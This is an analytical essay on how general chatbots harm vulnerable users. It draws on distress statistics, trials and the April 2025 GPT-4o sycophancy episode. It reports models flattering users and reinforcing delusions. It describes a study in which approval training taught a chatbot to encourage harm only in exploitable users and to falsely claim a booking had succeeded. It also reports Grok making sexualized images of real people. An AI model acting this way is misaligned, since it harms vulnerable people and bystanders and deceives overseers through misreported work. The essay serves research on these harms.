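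This is modest evidence that a general chatbot can help. The improvement was smaller than the roughly 3.3 points that clinicians usually consider important, and ChatGPT had no significant effect on anxiety or well-being. The comparison was exploratory, and more than a third of participants never completed the final survey. The researchers also excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment to reduce the risk of distress, so the result provides little evidence about the people most likely to be harmed.

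The evidence on loneliness is mixed too. According to the review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing a journal did, but in one study it helped less than texting a randomly chosen human peer. Sustained use might also do harm despite the short-term relief. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links it to lower well-being through less contact with people. *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* (Leung, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies of general-purpose models, found only seven that collected data as people used them, and concluded that the evidence was too uncertain to support routine unsupervised use in care.

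Suppose a chatbot prevents breakdowns in 40 of 1,000 lonely users and causes breakdowns in 10 others. Banning it would mean 40 breakdowns instead of 10. If nobody can predict who will be helped and who will be hurt, each of the 1,000 has a better chance of avoiding a breakdown with the chatbot, so even Frick's ex ante view would favor keeping it. But even if general chatbots help many vulnerable people, a company still has to justify the harm it could have avoided.

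Suppose a less flattering version would prevent 37 of the 40 breakdowns and cause only two. The total would then be five breakdowns, three that the chatbot no longer prevents and two that it causes. The company can't defend keeping the version that harms 10 people by pointing to the 40 it helps. The access argument is a strong objection to a ban, but it doesn't justify leaving out a safeguard that preserves most of the benefit.

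### Harm from exclusion in medical research

Medical researchers have learned that protecting people from research can hurt them. Thalidomide, which doctors prescribed for morning sickness around 1960, caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children. In 1977, partly in response, the US Food and Drug Administration advised companies to keep women who could become pregnant out of early drug trials. It reversed this policy in 1993.

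But thalidomide did so much damage because its makers sold it for use in pregnancy without properly testing its safety. Keeping women out of trials didn't fix that. Pregnant women still had epilepsy, asthma and depression, and their doctors still prescribed drugs for them, often with little evidence about the right dose or the danger to the baby. In 2020, the main trials of COVID-19 vaccines also excluded pregnant women, even though the disease was especially dangerous for them. When the vaccines arrived, these women had no evidence from those trials to help them decide whether to get vaccinated.

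Children had the same problem. In the 1950s, doctors gave babies the antibiotic chloramphenicol without knowing that newborns clear it from their bodies much more slowly than adults do, and some of the babies died. Children who were left out of trials still took the risk of an untested drug, but they took it in ordinary treatment, where nobody was systematically recording the results.

Under the 2024 Declaration of Helsinki, researchers should now weigh the harm of excluding vulnerable people against the harm of including them. Chatbot research has a similar gap in evidence about vulnerable people. Kuta and colleagues understandably excluded people in psychiatric treatment, but those people can use ChatGPT whenever they like. In October 2026, Diel, Weber and colleagues wrote in *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* that nobody had yet characterized how patients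 with mental disorders use these chatbots in everyday life.

This history is a good reason not to simply exclude vulnerable people, since many will use some chatbot anyway and the company will learn nothing about how to help them. But it doesn't support releasing a system to everyone and waiting for complaints, which is closer to how thalidomide reached pregnant women. Doctors who want better evidence about pregnancy run trials with consent, close monitoring and rules for stopping early. The equivalent for a chatbot would be a supervised study like Therabot's, in which staff read the replies and can phone a participant in danger.

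## Who is harmed, and how often

Proponents of all four positions assume that serious harm from chatbots falls mostly on a small share of people. The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates how many users show signs of severe distress in a given week. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time.

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Share of messages |
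|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some people belong in more than one row, so the rows can't be added together. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* drew attention to the first two counts, which are much more alarming than the percentages. Neither the counts nor the percentages measure how many people ChatGPT has harmed.

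### Why distress is not the same as harm

OpenAI's figures count people who seem distressed while using ChatGPT, whether or not ChatGPT contributed to their distress. They include a man who was suicidal before he opened the app, even if the chatbot persuaded him to call a friend. If a woman left her husband because of a delusion the chatbot encouraged, she would be counted only if her messages that week showed signs of delusion.

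Many people are this distressed without a chatbot contributing to it. A US government survey found that about 1.4% of adults made a suicide plan in 2023. If each of them was in danger for five or six weeks of the year and told ChatGPT about it in each of those weeks, the weekly rate of such conversations would be about 0.15% even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. About 1 in 300 people worldwide has schizophrenia, which is nearly five times OpenAI's figure for psychosis and mania combined, but many of them have few symptoms in a given week, don't use ChatGPT, or don't tell it what they are experiencing.

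The figures don't suggest that ChatGPT's users are unusually ill, but they don't show that ChatGPT is harmless either. If it had caused or worsened a tenth of the possible cases of psychosis and mania, that would be 56,000 people in one week, and the overall rate would still look unremarkable.

The figures are also uncertain. OpenAI says it has to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases. If its detector wrongly flagged 3 in 10,000 users, those mistakes would make up more than 40% of the 0.07% of users flagged. The detector will also miss people who hide their symptoms.

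A weekly figure also doesn't show how many people are affected over a year. If the same 1.2 million people showed signs of suicidal planning every week, the yearly total would be 1.2 million, but if they were different people each week, it would be about 62 million, or nearly 8% of users. The actual total must be somewhere in between, and the lower it is, the more the distress is concentrated in the same people.

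To estimate harm among people who are already in distress, we would need two more numbers:

people harmed = people in distress × chance of a bad reply × chance that the reply makes things worse

OpenAI reported how much its October 2025 update reduced bad replies, but not how common they were before or after. On a set of deliberately difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, the earlier GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted only 27% of the time, and the updated one 92%. Ordinary conversations are easier, so these figures don't show how often either version fails in normal use.

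The number of people harmed is unknown. Suppose that 1% of the 1.2 million people who show signs of suicidal planning each week get a bad reply, and that 1% of those replies make things worse. Then 120 people would be harmed each week. If both rates were 10%, the number would be 12,000. OpenAI's figures are compatible with either estimate.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have updated its estimates since October 2025. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), from February, reported more than 900 million weekly users but gave no new rates of distress. By September there were more than a billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). At the October 2025 rates, about 1.5 million of them would show signs of suicidal planning each week, but both the users and the models have changed since then.

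### The four-week trial

Randomly assigning people to different versions of a chatbot is the best way to find out what it does to them. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab did this in a trial of 981 people, whose average age was about 40 (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). Participants agreed to talk to ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They were split into nine groups, each combining a mode (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with a type of conversation (personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked).

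The differences between the groups were small. On a loneliness scale from 1 to 4, people who used either voice ended up 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely than people who used text, after the researchers adjusted for time spent with the chatbot. They were also slightly less emotionally dependent on it. Personal conversations left people 0.03 points lonelier than free choice did, but less dependent. (The adjustment makes the comparison between voice and text less reliable, because voice itself led people to spend more time with the chatbot.)

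The most widely discussed result was that people who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier by the end, saw less of other people, and showed more dependence and compulsive use. However, the researchers didn't assign people to heavy or light use. They accounted for how lonely each person was at the start, which helps, but someone who lost a friend in the second week might both become lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more.

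The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Overall, participants became slightly less lonely and socialized less, and Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

The bigger problem is that the trial, like a small A/B test, could easily have missed a rare catastrophe. If the participants were typical ChatGPT users, OpenAI's estimates imply that only one or two would show signs of suicidal planning in a given week, and probably at most one would show signs of psychosis or mania. Few participants used the chatbot heavily either, with an average of just over five minutes a day and nobody averaging more than 28.

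Still, it offers some clues about who is at risk. People who formed strong attachments to others, or who avoided their own emotions, tended to be lonelier at the end. People who had already used companion chatbots tended to become more dependent. The researchers treat these results as exploratory because they didn't control any of these traits, but the results are consistent with harm being unevenly distributed.

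### Anthropic's study of real conversations

Measuring rare harms requires a very large sample. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's values with Claude's, or lead the user to act against their own values. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated these risks in the rest from "none" to "severe".

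According to Anthropic's summary of the results, severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations. In a typical example, a user thinks that relatives and intelligence agencies are conspiring against them, and Claude repeatedly confirms their suspicions. Severe potential to distort values appeared in about 1 in 2,100 conversations, and severe potential to distort actions in about 1 in 6,000. Milder cases were much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 for each type.

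These rates refer to the *potential* for harm. The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message Claude had written. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. They think the true rates are probably higher, because someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never come back to say so.

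The risk varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three distortions, compared with less than 1% of conversations about software development. Software made up about 40% of use, which kept the overall average low. A company could therefore lower its average risk by attracting more programmers, without making the product safer for people who use it to discuss their relationships.

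About 1 in 300 conversations showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. The more vulnerable the user seemed, the more often the conversation had the potential to distort their judgment. This pattern is probably the best large-scale evidence that harm is concentrated. But the same AI model rated both the user's vulnerability and Claude's behavior from the same transcript, so an especially dramatic conversation may have received high ratings for both.

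The severe ratings are uncertain. The model's rating was within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels. Moderate potential to distort beliefs was about five times as common as severe potential, so if the model mistakenly rated 5% of the moderate cases as severe, those errors would make up about a quarter of the severe total. Sharma and colleagues also examined each conversation separately, so they can't tell whether a thousand severe conversations involved a thousand people or fifty.

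In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe potential for distortion became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers couldn't tell whether Claude had changed, users had become more willing to confide in it, or different people were leaving ratings. Conversations with this potential also received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. People who regretted acting on Claude's advice rated their conversations poorly. But those who had come to believe something false usually remained satisfied, so a company that relies on ratings will learn least about the most deeply deceived users.

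### Chat logs and psychiatric patients

Researchers have to read whole conversations to see how a delusion develops. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) covers 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who said a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. The users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and 21.2% of the chatbots' messages misrepresented the chatbot as sentient.

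These logs make it hard to dismiss the problem as a few odd replies taken out of context. But many of the 19 came from a support group for people with such experiences, and others had appeared in news stories, so this sample can't be used to estimate how common delusional spirals are. The logs also can't show what would have happened to these people without a chatbot.

Danish researchers led by Søren Dinesen Østergaard searched the psychiatric records of nearly 54,000 patients and found 38 whose chatbot use seemed to have had harmful consequences, such as worsening delusions. That is about 1 in 1,400, but it isn't a reliable estimate of how often harm occurs, because clinicians may not ask about chatbots and patients may not mention them. When a patient's delusions do involve a chatbot, it is also hard to know how the illness would have developed without it.

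It can be hard to tell how much a chatbot contributed to a patient's illness. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who believed that online media were sending him coded messages. Six weeks after doctors diagnosed psychosis and prescribed medication, he had improved little and was spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. Since the heavy use seems to have followed the diagnosis, the chatbot more likely interfered with his recovery than started his illness. In another case, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the patient's doctors considered the chatbot one of several factors and not the main cause.

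Reviews of the research have reached similarly cautious conclusions. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use chatbots, concludes that the evidence cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* covers 119 papers and finds that compulsive or dependent use is associated with mental health symptoms. That could be because chatbots make people ill, because ill people turn to chatbots, or both.

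Chatbots may well worsen psychosis. Friends and doctors generally try not to confirm a patient's delusions, and it would be surprising if thousands of messages confirming them made no difference. In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, clinicians say that many of their colleagues have seen a minority of users drift into delusion or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. Such reports are good evidence that the problem exists, but they are a poor basis for estimating its size.

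Newer models seem to be safer. In August 2026, the research group Transluce published tests of 77 versions of AI models, using more than 50,000 conversations with simulated users in crisis. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2 to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69 to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Many of the simulated users were deliberately difficult cases, so these percentages don't measure how often real users have such conversations. But the comparison suggests that much of the evidence from 2025 is about models that were considerably more dangerous than the latest ones.

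The rates range from 2 to 36%. If some companies can release a model that rarely encourages delusions, the others will struggle to argue that their higher rates are an unavoidable part of progress.

### Worse answers for people with less education

A chatbot can also harm a group by giving its members worse answers. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) tested models by asking them the same questions with short descriptions of different invented users. All the models did worse when the user was described as having less education or weaker English, and worst when both were true. Accuracy also dropped considerably for users described as being from Iran. Claude withheld information more often from users described as less educated.

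If real users experience the same thing, the people least able to spot wrong answers get the most of them. They may also depend on the chatbot more, because they have less access to a doctor or lawyer. An overall accuracy score would hide their higher error rate, especially if most users were well-educated English speakers.

But the models in this study are more than two years old, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the test on the leading models of late 2026. Newer models make fewer mistakes overall, which may have narrowed the gap, though a model can improve for everyone and still favor some users. Real people also rarely begin a question by describing their education, but many chatbots now remember earlier conversations, and a user's spelling and grammar may reveal much of the same information. It is reasonable to treat unequal answers as proven in older models, but whether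 current models give them is still an open question.

A company could settle this fairly cheaply by asking a new model the same questions in fluent and broken English before release, so that no real user would have to receive a bad answer.

### People who never used the product

In January 2026, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to edit photographs of real people, mostly women, so that they appeared in bikinis, underwear or sexual poses. Grok often posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate doesn't show how many of the people pictured were real or had consented. X limited image generation to paying subscribers, then said it had stopped Grok from editing real people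 into revealing clothes.

The cause of the harm is much clearer here than in the psychiatric cases. A person may become delusional without a chatbot, but these images wouldn't exist if Grok hadn't made them. Other software could have produced similar pictures, but Grok made it easy to create them in seconds and show them to the victim's followers.

A calculation of risk per user would leave out the people in the photographs, along with other bystanders. Avoiding the product wouldn't protect them, because anyone with a public photograph could become a target.

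An AI agent can harm bystanders even when nobody asks it to. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, an AI model targeted an uninvolved person who maintains a real software project. The institute says no harm resulted.

Ordinary conversations can affect bystanders too. In Sharma and colleagues' study, the user beliefs that Claude risked distorting were most often about what another person was thinking. Claude sometimes described a user's partner as abusive or narcissistic after hearing only the user's side. Some users then sent confrontational messages or ended relationships. Claude may have been right about some of these partners, but the ones it misjudged were harmed by a conversation they never saw.

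### What outsiders cannot measure

We can be confident that chatbots have encouraged delusions in real conversations, and that conversations with severe warning signs are rare overall but much more common on some subjects than others. The links between heavy use and loneliness, and between dependence and mental illness, are correlations. Nobody outside the companies can say how many people a chatbot has seriously harmed, or what share of the harm falls on any one group.

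Outsiders don't agree on how many people are exposed. Bodner, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support*, found estimates ranging from 3% to 70% of AI users, and settled on about 27%. Estimates depend a lot on definitions. epocrates, a medical reference service, describes an analysis of 620,699 publicly available ChatGPT conversations in which 0.21% concerned mental health under a strict definition and 4.90% under a broad one. Using the strict definition instead of the broad one could therefore make the same number of injuries look like a risk 23 times higher.

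Some researchers have tried to get around the lack of data by asking users for their chat logs. Jared Moore, who has studied how chatbots respond to people in crisis, told Tech Policy Press for *We need to know more about how AI is affecting mental health* that simulations weren't enough and researchers needed to see real conversations. But people who donate their logs are unlikely to be typical, and those who were hurt most may be unable or unwilling to take part. Companies can also share useful data without publishing users' private details. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, gave Transluce anonymized information about real mental health conversations, which helped it make its simulated users more realistic.

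Information about teenagers is especially scarce. OpenAI's October 2025 estimates didn't separate them from adults. The company had only just released its first report on teen use when *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) described failures in the alerts meant to tell parents when a child is in danger. More information may come out through lawsuits over deaths and delusions, or through an investigation in which several US states have subpoenaed OpenAI (Associated Press, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*, 2026).

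The companies could learn much more from the A/B tests they already run by checking whether people who received one version later showed more signs of crisis than those who received the other. If suicidal planning rose from 0.15% to 0.16% of a billion users, 100,000 more people would be in danger each week. Detecting that rise would take about 2.4 million people in each group. No university could easily run a trial that large, but the two groups together would make up only about half a percent of ChatGPT's weekly users.

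Even with this test, the company would miss injuries to people who stopped using the chatbot, hid their distress, or died. Counting them would mean linking chat data to hospital and death records, which would require the users' permission or very strong privacy protections. The test would also compare only two versions of the chatbot, so it couldn't show whether people would be better off with neither.

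## What averages miss, and whether the lessons reach those harmed

In April 2025, OpenAI found in an A/B test that people liked a new version of GPT-4o. The company released it to everyone, discovered that it flattered people excessively, and withdrew it within days. Supporters of iterative deployment can call this a success because real use revealed a fault that the tests had missed. It is less clear that the lesson protected the people most at risk.

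### The April 2025 update

OpenAI trains ChatGPT partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, the company scores them using several reward signals, including correctness and safety, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to like replies that agree with them. OpenAI later concluded that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

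In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) cites OpenAI co-founder John Schulman's suggestion that sycophancy probably arises when the same person asks the question and rates the answer. A paid rater has little reason to enjoy praise for a stranger's business plan.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers made many versions of the update, then ran A/B tests with some users on the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. According to four employees, users preferred the replies from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back every day.

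The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users excessively. The team set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. In OpenAI's milder account, some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody had explicitly told them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI did not require models to pass a sycophancy test before release, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI chose to rely on its favorable test results over its testers' impressions.

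The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users immediately complained. When one of them jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects more worrying reports. In one, a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT said it was proud of the user for speaking so clearly. On Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives in every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model.

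OpenAI then promised to treat problems with a model's personality as a reason to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, announce even subtle updates, and sometimes let volunteers try a model first. OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

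Lambert believes this was an honest mistake. He writes that the people who train chatbots' behavior don't have user engagement "remotely on their radar." Yet Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT had become an important measure for its product team by April 2025. Both accounts can be true, since the people who train a model may not be trying to make it addictive, while those who choose between versions may prefer the one that brings users back.

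### The fault that most users didn't notice

GG, the version OpenAI restored, was also sycophantic. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering, and GG, from late March, was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than the version before it.

OpenAI already had some warning of a more serious problem. In March, Altman and other leaders had received puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. But the company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

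Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to the hospital and three died, including Adam Raine, a California teenager who had begun talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March, before OpenAI released HH. Some of these people might have had a crisis anyway, but the danger wasn't limited to the few days HH was in use.

OpenAI acted on GPT-4o's obvious flattery in about three days. It did not replace GPT-4o as the default until August, with a model that was less validating and more willing to challenge delusions, and it released an update designed for people in distress in October. This difference is not surprising, because anyone could recognize the flattery and post examples online, such as the chatbot's praise for a soggy cereal cafe, while someone who believes a delusion, like the New York accountant who came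 to think he lived in a computer simulation, is much less likely to report a fault.

Evidence also suggests that OpenAI didn't need a public release to learn that such harm was possible. Around 2020, its policy researcher Gretchen Krueger tested how the company's technology handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She told the reporters that some of the later harm was "not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Those early tests couldn't show whether a particular update would hurt more vulnerable people, but they were a good reason to check.

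Courts may establish what else OpenAI knew. Florida sued in June 2026, alleging that the company suppressed internal safety warnings (Fortune, 2026). Later that month, 42 state attorneys general demanded OpenAI's records on subjects including sycophancy and user retention (Tech Times, *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe*, 2026). In October, eight states sued over harm to children and vulnerable adults (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026). These are allegations, but the records could show whether anyone at OpenAI connected the March emails with the decision to keep GG.

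### How training on approval can single out vulnerable users

HH flattered everybody, so OpenAI found out quickly. A model that behaved badly only with vulnerable people would be much harder to catch. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed how training could unintentionally produce such a model.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training, and had it talk to simulated users. In one setting, the users asked a chatbot therapist about problems such as gambling, drug use or violent urges. Another language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. They treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-ups and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-downs, trained the chatbot on them, and repeated the process with the new version.

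When every simulated user rewarded bad advice, the chatbot learned within a few rounds to encourage drug use or theft. In another setting, where a booking tool always failed, the chatbot learned to claim that it had booked the ticket.

The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users exploitable, describing them as gullible or too dependent on the therapist and the rest as independent. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behavior in the 2% while continuing to give the others appropriate advice. It could learn to do this without being told that a user was gullible, by using other differences between the two groups.

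A small calculation with invented ratings shows why. Suppose independent users rate good advice 8 and harmful encouragement 2, while exploitable users rate good advice 4 and harmful encouragement 9. If 2% of users are exploitable, the average ratings are:

- good advice for everyone: 0.98 × 8 + 0.02 × 4 = 7.92
- harmful encouragement for everyone: 0.98 × 2 + 0.02 × 9 = 2.14
- good advice for the 98% and harmful encouragement for the 2%: 0.98 × 8 + 0.02 × 9 = 8.02

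The model that targets vulnerable people scores highest on average, so a company that compared it with the honest model in a large enough A/B test would conclude that the targeting model was slightly better.

Standard safety tests didn't detect the problem either. On public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% exploitable users scored about the same as it had before training. This makes sense, because the test questions don't come from users like those 2%.

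Williams and colleagues tried two main repairs. One was to mix ordinary safety data into the training, but harmful behavior in the therapy setting hardly declined, even when this data made up 75% of the total. The model still did better on the public tests, so the repair made it look safer than it was. The other was to have a second AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about tickets and began talking people out of booking them, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

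Using paid raters should reduce the danger of targeting, because a model usually has no information about the rater who will judge it. The model can still learn tricks that work on raters in general.

The experiment shows that targeting can happen, but not how often it happens in real products. Its users were simulated, and the researchers told them what kind of advice to reward. The researchers found similar harmful behavior in models with up to 27 billion parameters, but these are still small compared with the leading models of 2026. OpenAI combined thumbs-up ratings with many other signals, and there is no public evidence that GPT-4o learned to single out vulnerable users. The researchers reply that their result matters as long as a few real users reward harmful answers, and it is hard to doubt that some do.

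Later work supports parts of this account. Sharma and colleagues analyzed real Claude conversations and found higher than average approval for exchanges that could distort a user's judgment. They also tested a preference model, which predicts the replies people will like so that a company can train on its predictions. It sometimes scored the more distorting reply higher, even though its developers had trained it to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. El and Zou (2025) argue in *Moloch's Bargain* that models can become misaligned when they compete for an audience's approval.

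Even feedback that seems harmless may not be safe to train on. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, a 2026 paper, includes an experiment in which researchers continuously update a model on feedback from simulated users who offer general praise or ask for clearer explanations, and who accept refusals without objection. If misalignment can emerge from this kind of training, a company can't prevent it just by deleting the ratings that reward bad advice.

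### How large a test would have to be

A company could try to catch such problems by measuring harm to vulnerable users directly in its A/B tests, but approval is much easier to measure. Suppose 100,000 users get the old version of a chatbot, another 100,000 get the new one, and the share who approve rises from 70% to 71%. If the two versions were equally popular, chance would produce a difference that large only about once in a million tests, so the company can be confident that people prefer the new version.

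Now suppose that 0.15% of users are vulnerable, the same as OpenAI's estimate of the share who show explicit signs of suicidal planning in a given week. During the test, 2% of vulnerable users suffer serious harm with the old version and 4% with the new one. Each group contains 150 vulnerable people, so the company should expect three people to be seriously harmed in the group using the old version and six in the group using the new one.

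If the company saw exactly those numbers, it would have learned very little, because nine flips of a fair coin split six to three or more unevenly about half the time. The actual counts would also vary by chance, and in about one test in five, the more dangerous version would cause no more injuries than the safer one.

A common standard is to want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The number of vulnerable people needed in each group is then:

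n ≈ [1.96 × √(2 × 0.03 × 0.97) + 0.84 × √(0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96)]² ÷ (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,140

Here 0.03 is the average of the two harm rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms, and 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of detection. To include 1,140 vulnerable people, each group needs about 760,000 users. The old version would harm about 23 vulnerable people in its group and the new one about 46, so the company would harm about 23 more people to learn that it shouldn't release the new version.

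This assumes that the company can count every injury. If it notices only half, it needs about 2,300 vulnerable people in each group, and the test causes about 46 additional injuries.

A small test will probably miss the harm, and a test large enough to detect it will hurt people. Releasing the new version to 500 million users without a test would be far worse, since it would harm an additional 15,000 vulnerable people compared with the old version. But this doesn't justify the 23 injuries if the company could have found the problem more safely.

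### Safer ways to look for rare harm

A company can test a model on simulated users who are all vulnerable, without involving 760,000 real people to reach 1,140 vulnerable ones. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o with GPT-5 using only 56 conversations. An AI model played a user with delusions, manic ideas or conspiracy theories for 20 turns, and research assistants graded the replies. In the ordinary ChatGPT interface, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behavior per reply as GPT-5, including flattery and support for delusions.

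But the results depended heavily on how the researchers accessed the model. Most outside tests use an API, a connection intended for software developers. GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the API as it did in ChatGPT, where it referred people to outside help 40 times as often. GPT-5 behaved somewhat better through the API than in ChatGPT. When the researchers tested the same API model again two months later, its behavior had reversed. OpenAI can avoid most of this problem by testing its own finished product, but that is harder for outsiders who want to check its results.

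Simulated users may also differ from real ones. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, a 2026 paper, describes training models to write messages that are hard to tell from a real person's, but leaves open whether the models reason as people do. Simulations are better for finding bad replies than for measuring the harm those replies cause, because even a perfect imitation of a delusional person's messages can't show whether a reply would have put that person in the hospital.

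Expert review worked in April 2025, when a few experienced testers noticed something that an A/B test had missed. But such impressions are sometimes wrong, and Lambert points out that models often seem slightly odd. When OpenAI had trained clinicians judge replies to people in distress, they agreed with each other only 71 to 77% of the time. An expert's doubt seems most useful as a reason to investigate before release. OpenAI could have responded to its testers' worries about HH by simulating a few dozen conversations with users who were losing touch with reality.

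Case reports are the remaining alternative. Doctors first linked thalidomide to birth defects by noticing individual cases, and the emails to Altman could have served a similar purpose. A chat log is especially useful because it shows exactly what the chatbot wrote. If it told someone to stop taking an antipsychotic, the company can see that the reply was bad without a control group. A case report usually arrives after somebody has been hurt, but reading it exposes nobody to a new risk, so a company has little excuse for ignoring it.

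### Whether the fixes worked

Defenders of iterative deployment can fairly say that OpenAI learned from the release of GPT-4o. It now tests for sycophancy, emotional reliance and mental health emergencies, and it has reported considerable improvements. The main results are in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), its October 2025 report on sensitive conversations, and *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026).

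| Change | Reported result | How OpenAI measured it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Sycophancy 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users than with GPT-4o | Random sample of replies in early A/B tests |
| GPT-5 update, October 2025 | 65% fewer unsatisfactory replies about psychosis, mania and self-harm, and 80% fewer about emotional reliance, than with the August version | Estimates from real conversations |
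| The same update | 39 to 52% fewer unsatisfactory replies than with GPT-4o | Clinicians' ratings of replies in difficult conversations |
| Better use of context, May 2026 | Safe replies up 50% in long conversations about suicide or self-harm | Internal tests built to resemble high-risk situations |

The August result is an average over all replies, so it doesn't show how GPT-5 treated the users most at risk. OpenAI acknowledged at the time that emotional dependency and distress were hard to measure because they seemed rare. The October results are more relevant because they concern people who showed signs of distress.

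OpenAI used the same detailed definitions of good and bad replies to train the October model and to measure its progress. A model can learn to satisfy those definitions without becoming equally helpful to patients, so the clinicians' ratings are probably a better guide than OpenAI's automated scores to how much safer people became after GPT-4o.

Outsiders have also found progress. Kirgis and colleagues confirmed that GPT-5 supported delusions less than GPT-4o did, though it remained sycophantic and rarely challenged the user. A team from Common Sense Media and Stanford judged GPT-5 better at recognizing mental health problems, but it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. The May 2026 changes, meant to address this weakness, include "safety summaries", short notes about warning signs in earlier conversations that ChatGPT can use when a user seems to be in serious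 danger.

When OpenAI tested these summaries in everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without them. This is encouraging because it means the company could protect a few people while making replies little worse for everyone else. It also means an A/B test based on approval would have given OpenAI no reason to add the summaries.

Overall, the evidence suggests that the lessons did reach vulnerable people who used ChatGPT later. This is the best case for iterative deployment, since the people who gained from the lessons were at least similar to those who bore the risk. But the improvements faced commercial pressure. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

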